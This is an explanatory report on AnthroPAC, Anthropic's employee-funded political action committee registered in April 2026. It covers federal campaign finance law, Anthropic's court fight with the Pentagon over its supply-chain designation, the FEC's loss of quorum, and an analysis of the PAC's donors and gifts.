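# AnthroPAC: Anthropic's Employee-Funded Political Action Committee

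## What Anthropic filed in April 2026, and the circumstances

AnthroPAC is the political action committee of Anthropic PBC, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. It collects voluntary contributions from Anthropic's employees and gives money to candidates for the United States Congress. Anthropic registered it with the Federal Election Commission on April 3, 2026, seven months before the midterm elections of November 3. The committee is small by the standards of American campaign finance. It had raised $403,937 by October 14, according to *AnthroPAC* (2026), a page in the election tracker of the AI news outlet Transformer. It is notable mostly for the accompanying promise to support candidates of both parties and for the timing of that promise, five weeks after President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

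A political action committee, or PAC, is a registered committee that raises money and spends it on elections. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) registers PACs for US federal elections, publishes their reports and enforces the limits on what they may take and give. American companies may not give their own money to candidates for Congress, but they may set up a PAC, pay its running costs and invite their employees to contribute personally. The legal name for such a PAC is a separate segregated fund, because the company must keep the fund's money apart from its own, and the company is called the connected organization. A super PAC may take unlimited sums, including from companies, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Some of the AI industry's best-known committees of 2026 were super PACs, but AnthroPAC is not one, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic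 files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* pointed out when the committee registered.

### The form and the promises

A new PAC registers by sending the FEC a form called a statement of organization. AnthroPAC's committee number is C00946111, and its connected organization is Anthropic PBC. Allison Rossi signed AnthroPAC's form. The Washington Examiner described Rossi as the treasurer of Anthropic, though the form's signature line is for the committee's treasurer, who is responsible for its reports.

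The form also has a box for a "Lobbyist/Registrant PAC", which is a committee that a registered lobbyist or an organization registered to lobby has set up or controls. AnthroPAC belongs in that category because Anthropic employs its own lobbyists and reports what it spends on them. The label lets readers of the public records connect the committee with a lobbying operation.

Beyond this, the form requires only an address, a custodian of records and a bank. It has no fields for a board of directors, policy aims or the balance between parties. Almost anyone can file it. On April 6, three days after Anthropic's filing, a private person registered AnthropPAC, whose name has one more "p" than AnthroPAC's. AnthropPAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026) lists no connected organization, carries the number C00946376, and has a one-line note attached: "Please don't make the machines that kill us all".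 Readers who search the FEC's records for Anthropic's committee can tell the two committees apart by their numbers.

Everything else that the public learned in April about how AnthroPAC would behave came through the press. The Hill's *Anthropic launches new corporate PAC to ramp up election spending* (2026) reported that employees alone would fund the committee, that they would do so voluntarily, and that it was "expected to be bipartisan". The Washington Examiner added that a board with members of both parties would oversee it, and that it would back House and Senate candidates whose views fit Anthropic's interest in shaping federal AI policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) likewise reported gifts to both parties, from employee contributions that the law caps at $5,000 per person per year. (The Washington Examiner gave this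 cap, wrongly, as $5,000 per candidate.)

Some of these promises only restated legal requirements. The law requires any company's PAC to be funded by employees who give voluntarily. Choosing candidates who suit the company is also what companies generally have PACs for. But no law requires a company PAC to give to both parties or to have a board of mixed membership, so on these two points the public had only Anthropic's word. The promise to support candidates "from both parties" also set no ratio between them, and on the narrowest reading one gift to each side would keep it. The promise can be tested only because AnthroPAC, like every federal PAC, has to report its contributions and disbursements to the FEC.

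### What was at stake in the midterms

The elections of November 3, 2026 were to fill all 435 House seats and about a third of Senate seats. The next Congress mattered more than most to AI companies because the United States had not settled how, or how far, to regulate their products. One open question was preemption, or whether a federal law should override the AI laws that states had passed.

Anthropic was already a large donor in this election by the time it registered AnthroPAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported on February 12 that Leading the Future, a super PAC with billionaire backers, planned to spend $125 million during the year to elect allies who favor lighter regulation. That day, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, an advocacy group that supports candidates who want safety rules for AI. But the company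 still had no lawful way to give money directly to a candidate's campaign under its own name.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

When Anthropic filed the form, it was also fighting the government in two courts. The fullest account of how this came about is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. The order begins with the undisputed facts.

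US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had never allowed lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision, or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not directly see what the military did with the model.

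In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be used safely in weapons, and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing law. If so, a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it appears to.

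Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement, in a statement carried by the Maryland radio station WFMD and other outlets. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed less about what the military should do with Claude than about who was entitled to decide that and whether existing law was a sufficient safeguard.

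Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk, excluding it from military supply as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. As Judge Lin later remarked, the second threat is hard to reconcile with the first because it treats the company as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

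On the afternoon of February 27, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination is dated March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

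More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. The company estimated that if those actions stood, they would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to file in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The suit in San Francisco challenged the presidential order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and a designation under a 2010 defense procurement law. A separate petition to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit challenged a second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

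On March 26 Judge Lin suspended the measures before the San Francisco court, while leaving the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government appealed on April 2, and Anthropic registered AnthroPAC the next day, while still waiting for the D.C. Circuit's first order. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. Its judges gave more weight to avoiding judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict than to what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." They did agree to hear the case quickly, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case with its docket.

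The later rulings split in the same way. In her August 27 order, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is based on the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The government's whole rationale rested on one four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has deployed it. The judge did reject Anthropic's claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

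Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. Because the statutes differ, the two results can both stand in principle, but the reasoning is harder to reconcile. Judge Lin examined the officials' motives and found that they wanted to make an example of a critic, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority treated weighing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's job and found nothing unconstitutional in how he had done it.

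The administration was divided over the company. On September 3, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On September 29, four days after the defeat in the D.C. Circuit, Amodei stood with Trump and other AI executives at a press briefing outside the West Wing.

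On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by the start of December 2026. At that point, the district court in San Francisco had struck down one designation and the D.C. Circuit had upheld the other.

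### Why April 2026?

The sequence of dates suggests that Anthropic sought allies in Congress because the administration had turned on it, but neither the timing nor a plausible motive shows that this was the reason. The evidence for the motive is a memo that Amodei sent employees on February 27, the day of Trump's order, and that The Information later published. According to the summary in Judge Lin's order, Amodei concluded that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it did not support Trump, supported AI regulation and held to its two limits. An executive who believes that partisanship cost the company its largest government customer has an obvious reason to want a committee that gives to Republicans as well as Democrats.

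Much of the other evidence suggests that Anthropic was building a political operation anyway. According to Legilist, a database of lobbying disclosures, Anthropic spent $250,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2024, $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.01 million in the third. That growth came before newspapers reported the quarrel with the Pentagon in January 2026. Spending then dipped to $840,000 in the last quarter of 2025 and rose to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, a figure that also appears in the lobbying report posted by Anthropic (2026) on April 20. The last increase is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic broke with the Pentagon that quarter and an election was also approaching. The gift to Public First is stronger evidence, because Anthropic announced it two weeks before Trump's order.

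PACs are also common among technology companies of Anthropic's size. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta already had them. The election calendar was another reason to register in the spring. A PAC must be registered for six months before it can qualify for the higher limit on donations to candidates, and one that registered after early May would not have met that requirement by election day.

Anthropic kept expanding its political work after the filing. In October it announced a "presidential engagement" effort for the 2028 election, with the stated aim of reaching "every serious candidate and elected official, in both parties" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*). On this evidence, Anthropic would probably have formed a PAC in 2026 even without the dispute. The dispute may have sped up the filing or made the company more eager to publicize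 donations to both parties, but the court record and the April 3 reports cited above don't establish either.

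## How a company PAC works in law

AnthroPAC exists under an exception to section 30118 of title 52 of the U.S. Code, *Contributions or expenditures by national banks, corporations, or labor organizations*, which bars corporations from contributing to candidates for federal office. The ban covers loans, services and "anything of value" as well as cash. Candidates may not knowingly accept such contributions, and a company's officers and directors may not consent to them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (the "PBC" in its name), which means that its charter commits it to a public purpose besides profit, but the ban still applies to it in full.

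Section 30118 also forbids companies to make "expenditures" in federal elections, but the Supreme Court struck down most of that ban in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Companies may now spend without limit on independent expenditures, such as advertisements for or against a candidate that they do not coordinate with any campaign, but they still may not contribute to candidates.

### The exception for a separate segregated fund

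Section 30118 excludes three activities from its definition of a contribution or expenditure. A company may send political messages to its own shareholders and managerial staff, and it may run nonpartisan drives to get them to register and vote. It may also pay for "the establishment, administration, and solicitation of contributions to a separate segregated fund", so covering these costs for its PAC does not legally count as a contribution. The money the PAC gives to candidates must come from personal contributions, mainly from the company's shareholders and its salaried managers and professionals.

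The fund is separate from the company only financially. The FEC's *Understanding the SSF and its connected organization* (SSF stands for separate segregated fund) explains that the company may control the fund. It adds that many companies adopt bylaws for their PACs, but the law does not require them, and a PAC need not file them unless the FEC asks. Readers therefore cannot use the public record to check whether AnthroPAC has the board with members of both parties that the press described in April.

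According to the FEC's *Fundraising for a separate segregated fund (SSF)*, the company may spend as much as it likes on setting up the PAC, running it and asking for contributions, and it does not report this spending to the FEC. If the PAC pays such a bill from its own account, it must report the payment as an operating expenditure, and the company may reimburse it within 30 days. The company may not add its own money to the fund that goes to candidates, either directly or by repaying employees for their contributions, for example through a bonus.

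AnthroPAC's figures fit this arrangement. Transformer lists $198,250 in gifts to candidates, plus payments to party committees and other PACs that add up to $123,500. Together these come to $321,750, within $100 of the $321,669 that AnthroPAC had spent by October 14. That leaves almost nothing for lawyers, accountants or software, so Anthropic presumably pays for these itself. This lets nearly every dollar that employees contribute go to politicians, but how much Anthropic spends on these costs is not public.

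### How much may each party to the chain give?

The law limits both how much a person can give to the PAC and how much the PAC can give to others. The limits below come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). Most limits on the PAC's own contributions depend on whether it has become a multicandidate committee, which takes time and activity.

| Gift | Before multicandidate status | With multicandidate status |
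|---|---|---|
| Employee to company PAC | $5,000 per year | $5,000 per year |
| Company PAC to a candidate | $3,500 per election | $5,000 per election |
| Company PAC to a national party committee | $44,300 per year | $15,000 per year |
| Company PAC to a party's state, district and local committees, combined | $10,000 per year | $5,000 per year |
| Company PAC to another PAC | $5,000 per year | $5,000 per year |

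The limits apply separately to the primary and the general election, so a PAC without multicandidate status can give a candidate $7,000 over a campaign ($3,500 per election), and one with the status can give $10,000. The FEC adjusts the $3,500 and $44,300 limits for inflation every two years, but the $5,000 limits stay fixed, so the advantage of qualifying shrinks over time.

Each employee may give the committee up to $5,000 per calendar year, however many candidates it supports. The Washington Examiner mistakenly described this cap as "per candidate", probably because it confused the cap with the $5,000 that a multicandidate PAC may give a candidate for each election. AnthroPAC gave to 81 candidates, so a per-candidate cap would have let one employee contribute $405,000, slightly more than the committee raised in total by mid-October. A spouse has a separate limit, even in a couple with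 one income, according to a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie.

On June 30, 2026, in the middle of the campaign, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The ruling did not change the amounts in the table. The limits on company PACs stand, according to the law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), and so do those on gifts from PACs to parties, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*. But a gift to a party can now help its candidates more. A PAC that has already given a candidate the maximum can also give to the candidate's party, which may now spend without limit in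 coordination with that campaign.

### Multicandidate status and the $3,500 gifts

A company PAC becomes a multicandidate committee once six months have passed since its registration, more than 50 people have paid into it and it has supported five or more federal candidates with contributions. The FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee (SSF)* sets no minimum amount for the five contributions. The multicandidate contribution limits apply as soon as the PAC meets all three conditions. A PAC affiliated with an older one that has qualified shares its status, but Anthropic had no older PAC.

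AnthroPAC easily met two of the conditions. It gave to far more than five candidates, and because no one may give it more than $5,000 a year, it needed at least 81 contributors to raise $403,937. But it registered on April 3, so under the six-month requirement it could not qualify before October 3, a month before the election. Until then it could give a candidate no more than $3,500 per election.

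AnthroPAC's gifts appear to reflect this limit. Of the 81 candidates, 25 received exactly $3,500, 55 received less, and only one received more. Transformer links three of the $3,500 totals to two filings each, which suggests that AnthroPAC gave in installments and stopped at $3,500. But the limit applies to each election, so AnthroPAC could have given $7,000 to a candidate whose primary was still ahead. It may have stopped at $3,500 because many states had held their primaries by the summer, leaving only the general election to give for, or because it had decided to treat every candidate alike.

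The exception is Senator James Risch, an Idaho Republican, who received $7,500 in two gifts. At least one of them exceeded the $3,500 limit for a new PAC. The likeliest lawful explanation is that AnthroPAC made the larger gift after it qualified and that the two gifts were for different elections. It would have had little time to do this, because it could have qualified no earlier than October 3 and its last report before the election ran to October 14. Any later gifts belong in the report that committees file in December.

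AnthroPAC's Form 1M would show when the higher limit began. A committee must file the form within ten days of qualifying, and according to the FEC's instructions (2004), it verifies the date the committee qualified. AnthroPAC's registration date shows only that it could not have qualified before October 3. If it qualified that day, its form was due by October 13. A committee that has qualified must also notify each campaign it gives money to of its status in writing, and mark that status on the front of every later report.

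Between June 29 and September 25, AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to each of four national party committees, the House and Senate campaign arms of both parties. That is exactly the limit for a multicandidate committee, but AnthroPAC had not yet qualified as one and could have given each of them $44,300. Perkins Coie points out that qualifying raises a PAC's limit for candidates but lowers its limits for parties. AnthroPAC could therefore give parties more in its first six months than it could afterward, but it left about two thirds of that higher limit unused. Perhaps it planned to give a steady yearly amount that would still be lawful in 2027, or had no more money to spare.

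The list includes two $3,500 payments from AnthroPAC to Fongress PAC, dated August 25 and September 18. The $7,000 total is above the $5,000 that one PAC may give another in a year, but this is not necessarily a violation. The second entry may be a replacement for a check that never cleared, or Fongress PAC may have been collecting for several committees, in which case each committee's limit would apply.

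### The company PAC, the super PAC and the nonprofit

A company with political aims can use channels other than a PAC, and the law treats each differently. The main alternatives are super PACs and nonprofit advocacy groups called 501(c)(4) organizations, after the section of the tax code that exempts them from income tax.

| | Company PAC | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may give | Mainly the company's shareholders, managers and professionals, from personal money | Individuals, companies and unions | Individuals, companies and unions |
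| Limit per donor | $5,000 per year | None | None |
| Gifts to candidates | Yes, within the limits | No | No |
| Other election spending | Gifts to parties and other PACs | Independent expenditures | Independent expenditures and gifts to super PACs, but not as its main activity |
| Donors' names | Public | Public | Generally not public |

Two court decisions, *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010) and *Carey v. FEC* (2011), allow a company to give to a super PAC despite the wording of section 30118. A note to the FEC's regulation acknowledges them. The courts reasoned that spending no campaign controls cannot corrupt a candidate the way a gift can. A super PAC may not accept company money if it contributes to candidates. A company can therefore spend millions on an election through a super PAC, but if it wants its own committee to give to a candidate, it needs a company PAC, which can give only small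 sums.

The disclosure rules divide organizations differently than the limits do. The Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2018) explains that both kinds of political committee must register with the FEC and report periodically, while a 501(c)(4) organization reports only certain kinds of election spending. A company PAC's reports name everyone who gives more than $200 in a year, with their employer and occupation, and list every gift to a candidate or another committee. They do not include the company's spending on the PAC's overhead or the reasons for choosing a candidate.

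The network around Public First, which Anthropic supports, uses two of these forms. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) organization that does not have to disclose its donors, but its affiliated super PACs must disclose theirs, according to the influence tracker run by Citation Needed. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC called Public First in May, and FEC filings made the gift public in July, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported. Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit, Public First Action, in February and chose to announce the gift the same day. No FEC report by the nonprofit would ordinarily have named Anthropic as the donor.

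### The ban on gifts by federal contractors

The differences between these forms are greater when the company sells to the government. Section 30119 of the same title of the U.S. Code, *Contributions by Government contractors*, forbids anyone with a federal contract from contributing to a party, committee or candidate, or "to any person for any political purpose or use". The ban is meant to prevent "pay to play", in which companies give to politicians in the hope of winning government business. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2015 against a First Amendment challenge.

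Under the regulations in the eCFR's *Federal Contractors*, the ban begins when the agency asks for proposals or when negotiations start, whichever comes first. It ends when the contractor has finished the work or negotiations have stopped, whichever is later. It does not apply to state and local elections.

The ban on contributions by federal contractors matters to any corporation that wants to fund a super PAC. *Citizens United* did not repeal the ban, and super PACs may not accept money from contractors, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* explains, although an ordinary company may give a super PAC $10 million. For corporate contributions to candidates, the ban might look redundant, because section 30118 already forbids them. The FEC takes roughly this view in its guidance for campaigns, *Federal government contractors*, which describes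 the ban as applying mainly to partnerships, some limited liability companies and individuals.

Sludge's *Government Contractors Are Making Political Contributions, Despite Longstanding Ban* (2019) counted at least seven companies with active federal contracts that gave to PACs in the 2018 election cycle. One of them, Alpha Marine Services of Louisiana, had Defense Department contracts worth more than $80 million and gave $100,000 to a super PAC allied with House Republican leaders.

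An explicit exemption in Section 30119 allows a federal contractor to set up and run a company PAC, legally called a separate segregated fund, and to ask for contributions to it on the same terms as any other company. The regulations also allow a contractor's employees, officers and shareholders to give from their personal assets. Anthropic could therefore pay AnthroPAC's overhead, and its staff could contribute, whether or not the company was a federal contractor at the time.

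Anthropic was very probably a federal contractor when it made its February gift. Its two-year agreement with the Pentagon dated from July 2025, and the two sides were still negotiating its terms on March 4. If that agreement counts as a contract under section 30119, Anthropic could not lawfully have given company money to a super PAC on February 12.

It is less clear whether Anthropic could legally give $20 million to Public First Action. A nonprofit that supports candidates is arguably a "person" receiving money for a "political purpose", and on that reading a contractor may not fund it. On a narrower reading, the ban applies only to money meant for federal elections, so a contractor could fund a group's general work, such as lobbying or public education. The narrower reading fits better with the regulations, which exempt state and local elections, but whether the gift was legal would then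 depend largely on its terms. The company gave to the nonprofit, while Amodei personally gave to the super PAC. This is consistent with caution about the ban, but it is not evidence of why Anthropic arranged the giving this way.

A company unsure of such a point can normally ask the FEC for an advisory opinion, a formal ruling on its planned conduct that the company can rely on. The FEC could not issue advisory opinions in 2026.

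### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC has six seats, and the law requires four votes for any important decision. The commission lost its quorum on May 1, 2025, when it fell below four members. On April 6, 2026, three days after AnthroPAC registered, the agency's lawyers told a federal court in the FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) that nobody could authorize them to defend the agency in a lawsuit. The commission had only two members left when CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) appeared on October 7, and it still had no quorum on election day. The FEC had lost its quorum three times before, each time for a shorter period.

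Without four members, the commission could not open investigations, complete audits, impose fines, write rules or hold public meetings, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). Its staff could still help filers, review committees' reports, publish the data, take in new complaints and continue investigations the commission had already approved, according to the FEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). Staff also kept flagging contributions that appeared to exceed the limits.

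This meant that AnthroPAC still had to file public reports, but the commission could not penalize it. If commission staff had doubts about the payments to Fongress PAC or Senator Risch, they could only write to the treasurer and ask for an explanation or a correction. The same was true for every other committee in the election, including super PACs that spent hundreds of times as much.

NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026) reports that the FEC's chair, Shana Broussard, counted 190 pending enforcement matters in December 2025 and 195 the following spring. On April 30 she publicly urged the administration and the Senate to act on the president's nominees. Broussard (2026) wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four." By December the backlog had passed 300.

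The limits remained law throughout, and the FEC has five years to seek civil penalties, so it could pursue a 2026 violation as late as 2031. But the delay protects some offenders, who pay no civil penalty if their cases expire unheard. About a third of the cases in the backlog were close to that deadline in December, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). A committee's treasurer in 2026 could reasonably expect new complaints to wait behind the old ones.

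Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission in February. The Senate Rules Committee held no hearing until after the election, then approved them along party lines on December 1 (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate planned to vote on December 7. Their confirmation would give the commission exactly four members, two from each party. Every enforcement action needs four votes, so any one commissioner could block it.

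## Who pays into AnthroPAC, and who decides

When Anthropic registered AnthroPAC, press reports said that employees would fund it voluntarily and a board would oversee it. "Voluntary" has a narrower meaning in campaign finance law than in everyday speech. Under FEC regulations, a contribution to a company PAC is voluntary if the PAC obtained it by permitted means. This depends on how the company asked, not on how willing the employee felt.

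### How a company may ask, and whom

The eCFR's *Separate segregated funds* bars a PAC from using money obtained through force, job discrimination or financial reprisal, or by threatening these. A company may not make payments to its PAC a condition of employment, even if it offers to refund them. Anyone who asks an employee to contribute must say at the time that the fund has a political purpose and that the employee may refuse without reprisal. A written request must include both statements.

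The company may suggest an amount, but if it does, it must tell employees that they are free to give more or less and that it will not favor or disadvantage anyone for the amount they give or for declining.

These rules deal with threats better than with subtler pressure. They do not stop a manager from asking a subordinate to contribute, and an employee may suspect that giving would please someone senior. The people who run the PAC know who gave, and anyone can look up the larger donors in FEC records.

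The regulations also limit whom a company may ask for contributions. It may ask its restricted class as often as it likes. The eCFR's *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity* defines this class as the company's stockholders, its "executive or administrative personnel", and the families of both. Those personnel include salaried employees with policymaking, managerial, professional or supervisory responsibilities, and professionals here means people such as engineers and lawyers. The definition excludes hourly workers, outside consultants and professionals whom a union represents.

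Most employees of an AI developer probably fall inside the restricted class, because so many of them are engineers, researchers or managers, whereas most of a supermarket chain's staff would fall outside it. An employee can also qualify as a stockholder, but only if their interest in the stock has vested, they have a right to dividends and they control any vote that the shares carry.

The company may ask its remaining employees for contributions only twice a year, and only by mail to their homes. It must appoint an outside custodian to collect the replies, so that neither the company nor the PAC can learn who declined. Employees who give small amounts this way (a single gift of up to $50, or several that total no more than $200 in a year) can also stay anonymous. The restricted class has no such protection, so Anthropic could find out which of its engineers had given nothing by comparing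 the PAC's records with its staff list.

All these limits apply to asking. A company PAC may accept an unsolicited contribution from anyone whom the law allows to contribute.

### The bar on foreign nationals

Federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing to any federal, state or local election in the US. The FEC's current guidance, *Foreign nationals*, defines the term as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A researcher with a green card may therefore give to AnthroPAC, but one on a temporary work visa may not, however long they have lived in the country. AI companies recruit from all over the world, so this rule probably excludes more potential donors at Anthropic than at a typical American company.

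The rule also bars the PAC from knowingly accepting a prohibited contribution. This includes accepting money without asking about the donor's nationality when the PAC knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to ask. A foreign address or bank account is such a fact, but a surname alone is not, according to a 1998 advisory opinion that the guidance cites on surnames. An employer generally knows more about its staff than a campaign knows about a stranger who sends a check, and it may have sponsored an employee's visa, so AnthroPAC would find it harder than most committees to plead ignorance. A PAC that discovers it has deposited a foreign national's money has 30 days to refund it, according to the FEC's earlier article *Foreign nationals* (2017).

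Foreign nationals also may not take part, directly or indirectly, in managing a committee or deciding its contributions. The 2017 article's advice for American subsidiaries of foreign companies adds that foreign nationals may not help select the people who run the PAC. The article describes one subsidiary whose directors, four of them foreign nationals, voted to set up a "contribution committee" with $50,000 of company money and appointed the only American director as its sole member. That director alone chose which state and local candidates would receive money, but the FEC still treated the contributions as violations because the foreign directors had taken part in the decision to create and fund the committee. The company and the four directors paid a civil penalty.

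Applying this principle, the FEC has consistently found violations where foreign nationals took part in a corporate PAC's management or contribution decisions, according to Political Law Briefing, a legal blog. Foreign nationals may do unpaid work for a PAC as long as they take no part in its decisions. A foreign engineer at Anthropic could design AnthroPAC's website as a volunteer, for instance, but could not sit on the board that chooses recipients.

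### What AnthroPAC raised, and from whom

AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by October 14, 2026, and had $82,268 left. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page that compiles employees' political contributions from FEC filings, is the most detailed public account of where the money came from. In mid-October it listed 384 contributions to AnthroPAC, worth $360,074. Named employees therefore supplied at least 89 percent of the total, which supports the description of the committee as employee-funded.

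The remaining $43,863 does not contradict that description. PACs need not name donors who have given $200 or less in a year, and Transformer probably compiled the list before it had AnthroPAC's last pre-election report. The timing may explain more of the gap, because AnthroPAC names even some people who gave only $50.

The 384 entries include many repeat payments and come from 153 people, if two very similar names belong to the same person. The participation rate can't be calculated from the filings alone because they don't give the size of Anthropic's staff. In a workforce of 3,000, 153 donors would be about 5 percent, and in one of 5,000, about 3 percent. The rate among those who could lawfully give would be somewhat higher, since some of the staff are foreign nationals. Either way, the great majority of employees do not appear on the list. This is modest evidence that contributing really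 was optional, because a company that pressured its staff heavily would probably have collected from more of them.

Fifty-one people, exactly a third of the donors, gave $5,000, the most the law allows in a year, and all but one of them gave it in a single payment. Their $255,000 made up 71 percent of the itemized money. About 27 others had each made five payments of $416. Twelve such payments come to $4,992, just under the annual cap, so these donors seem to have signed up to give the maximum in monthly instalments.

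Several of the smaller amounts fit the same pattern. Payments of $208 and $83 are one-twelfth of $2,500 and $1,000, rounded to the nearest dollar. Regular sums like these suggest payroll deductions, which the regulations allow a company to arrange for its restricted class, though Transformer's list does not show how anyone paid.

Someone who had made five monthly payments by the fall would make seven or eight by the end of the year, giving about $3,000 in 2026, and would give $4,992 in a full year. If all 27 monthly donors continued, they would give almost $135,000 in 2027 without AnthroPAC having to ask them again. The 51 who gave $5,000 at once had reached their limit and couldn't give more until January, when AnthroPAC would have to persuade them again.

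The filings also list each donor's occupation. The table groups the 153 donors by the job titles they reported, with amounts rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Role | Donors | Total given | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 90 | $260,000 | $2,900 |
| Public policy staff | 21 | $29,800 | $1,400 |
| Co-founders | 3 | $12,100 | $4,000 |
| Other staff | 39 | $58,200 | $1,500 |

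People with the title "member of technical staff," which Anthropic gives its engineers and researchers, supplied 72 percent of the money. The other donors work mostly in sales, recruiting, communications, finance and research program management. About a third of all donors have "manager" in their titles.

AnthroPAC gets far more of its money from engineers than from policy staff, though it most directly helps the policy staff in their work with members of Congress and their aides. The 21 policy staff who donated make up about one in seven donors but gave only 8 percent of the money, and just two of them gave $5,000.

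Three of Anthropic's co-founders are on the list. Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish gave $5,000 each, and Jared Kaplan was paying in instalments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is not on the list, although he gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First. His absence may mean little, since he could have given at most $5,000, a little over 1 percent of what AnthroPAC raised.

### The board that chooses the recipients

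Contributions to AnthroPAC go into a common fund, and people other than the donors choose which politicians receive the money. Because the law lets a company control its PAC, "employee-funded" describes only where the money comes from, not who decides how to spend it.

The regulations also let a PAC give donors more say. It may make its contributors members of the fund and let only members choose the candidates, or it may collect contributions that employees have earmarked for a particular candidate and pass them on. The April press reports described neither arrangement at AnthroPAC, only the "bipartisan board of directors" that the Washington Examiner mentioned.

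That phrase does not specify how many members the board has, who appoints them, how long they serve or whether donors have any vote. It is also unclear what makes the board bipartisan and whether its members are executives, lobbyists or ordinary employees. An equal number of Republicans and Democrats could give each side a veto, but a board with only one member from one of the parties might also be called bipartisan. A board of lobbyists would have reason to favor the lawmakers Anthropic most needs to reach, while one elected by donors would have more reason to follow the donors' politics.

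No rule requires Anthropic to answer these questions. But if the board decides on contributions, by law every member must be a US citizen or permanent resident.

### Do donors punish a PAC that gives to both parties?

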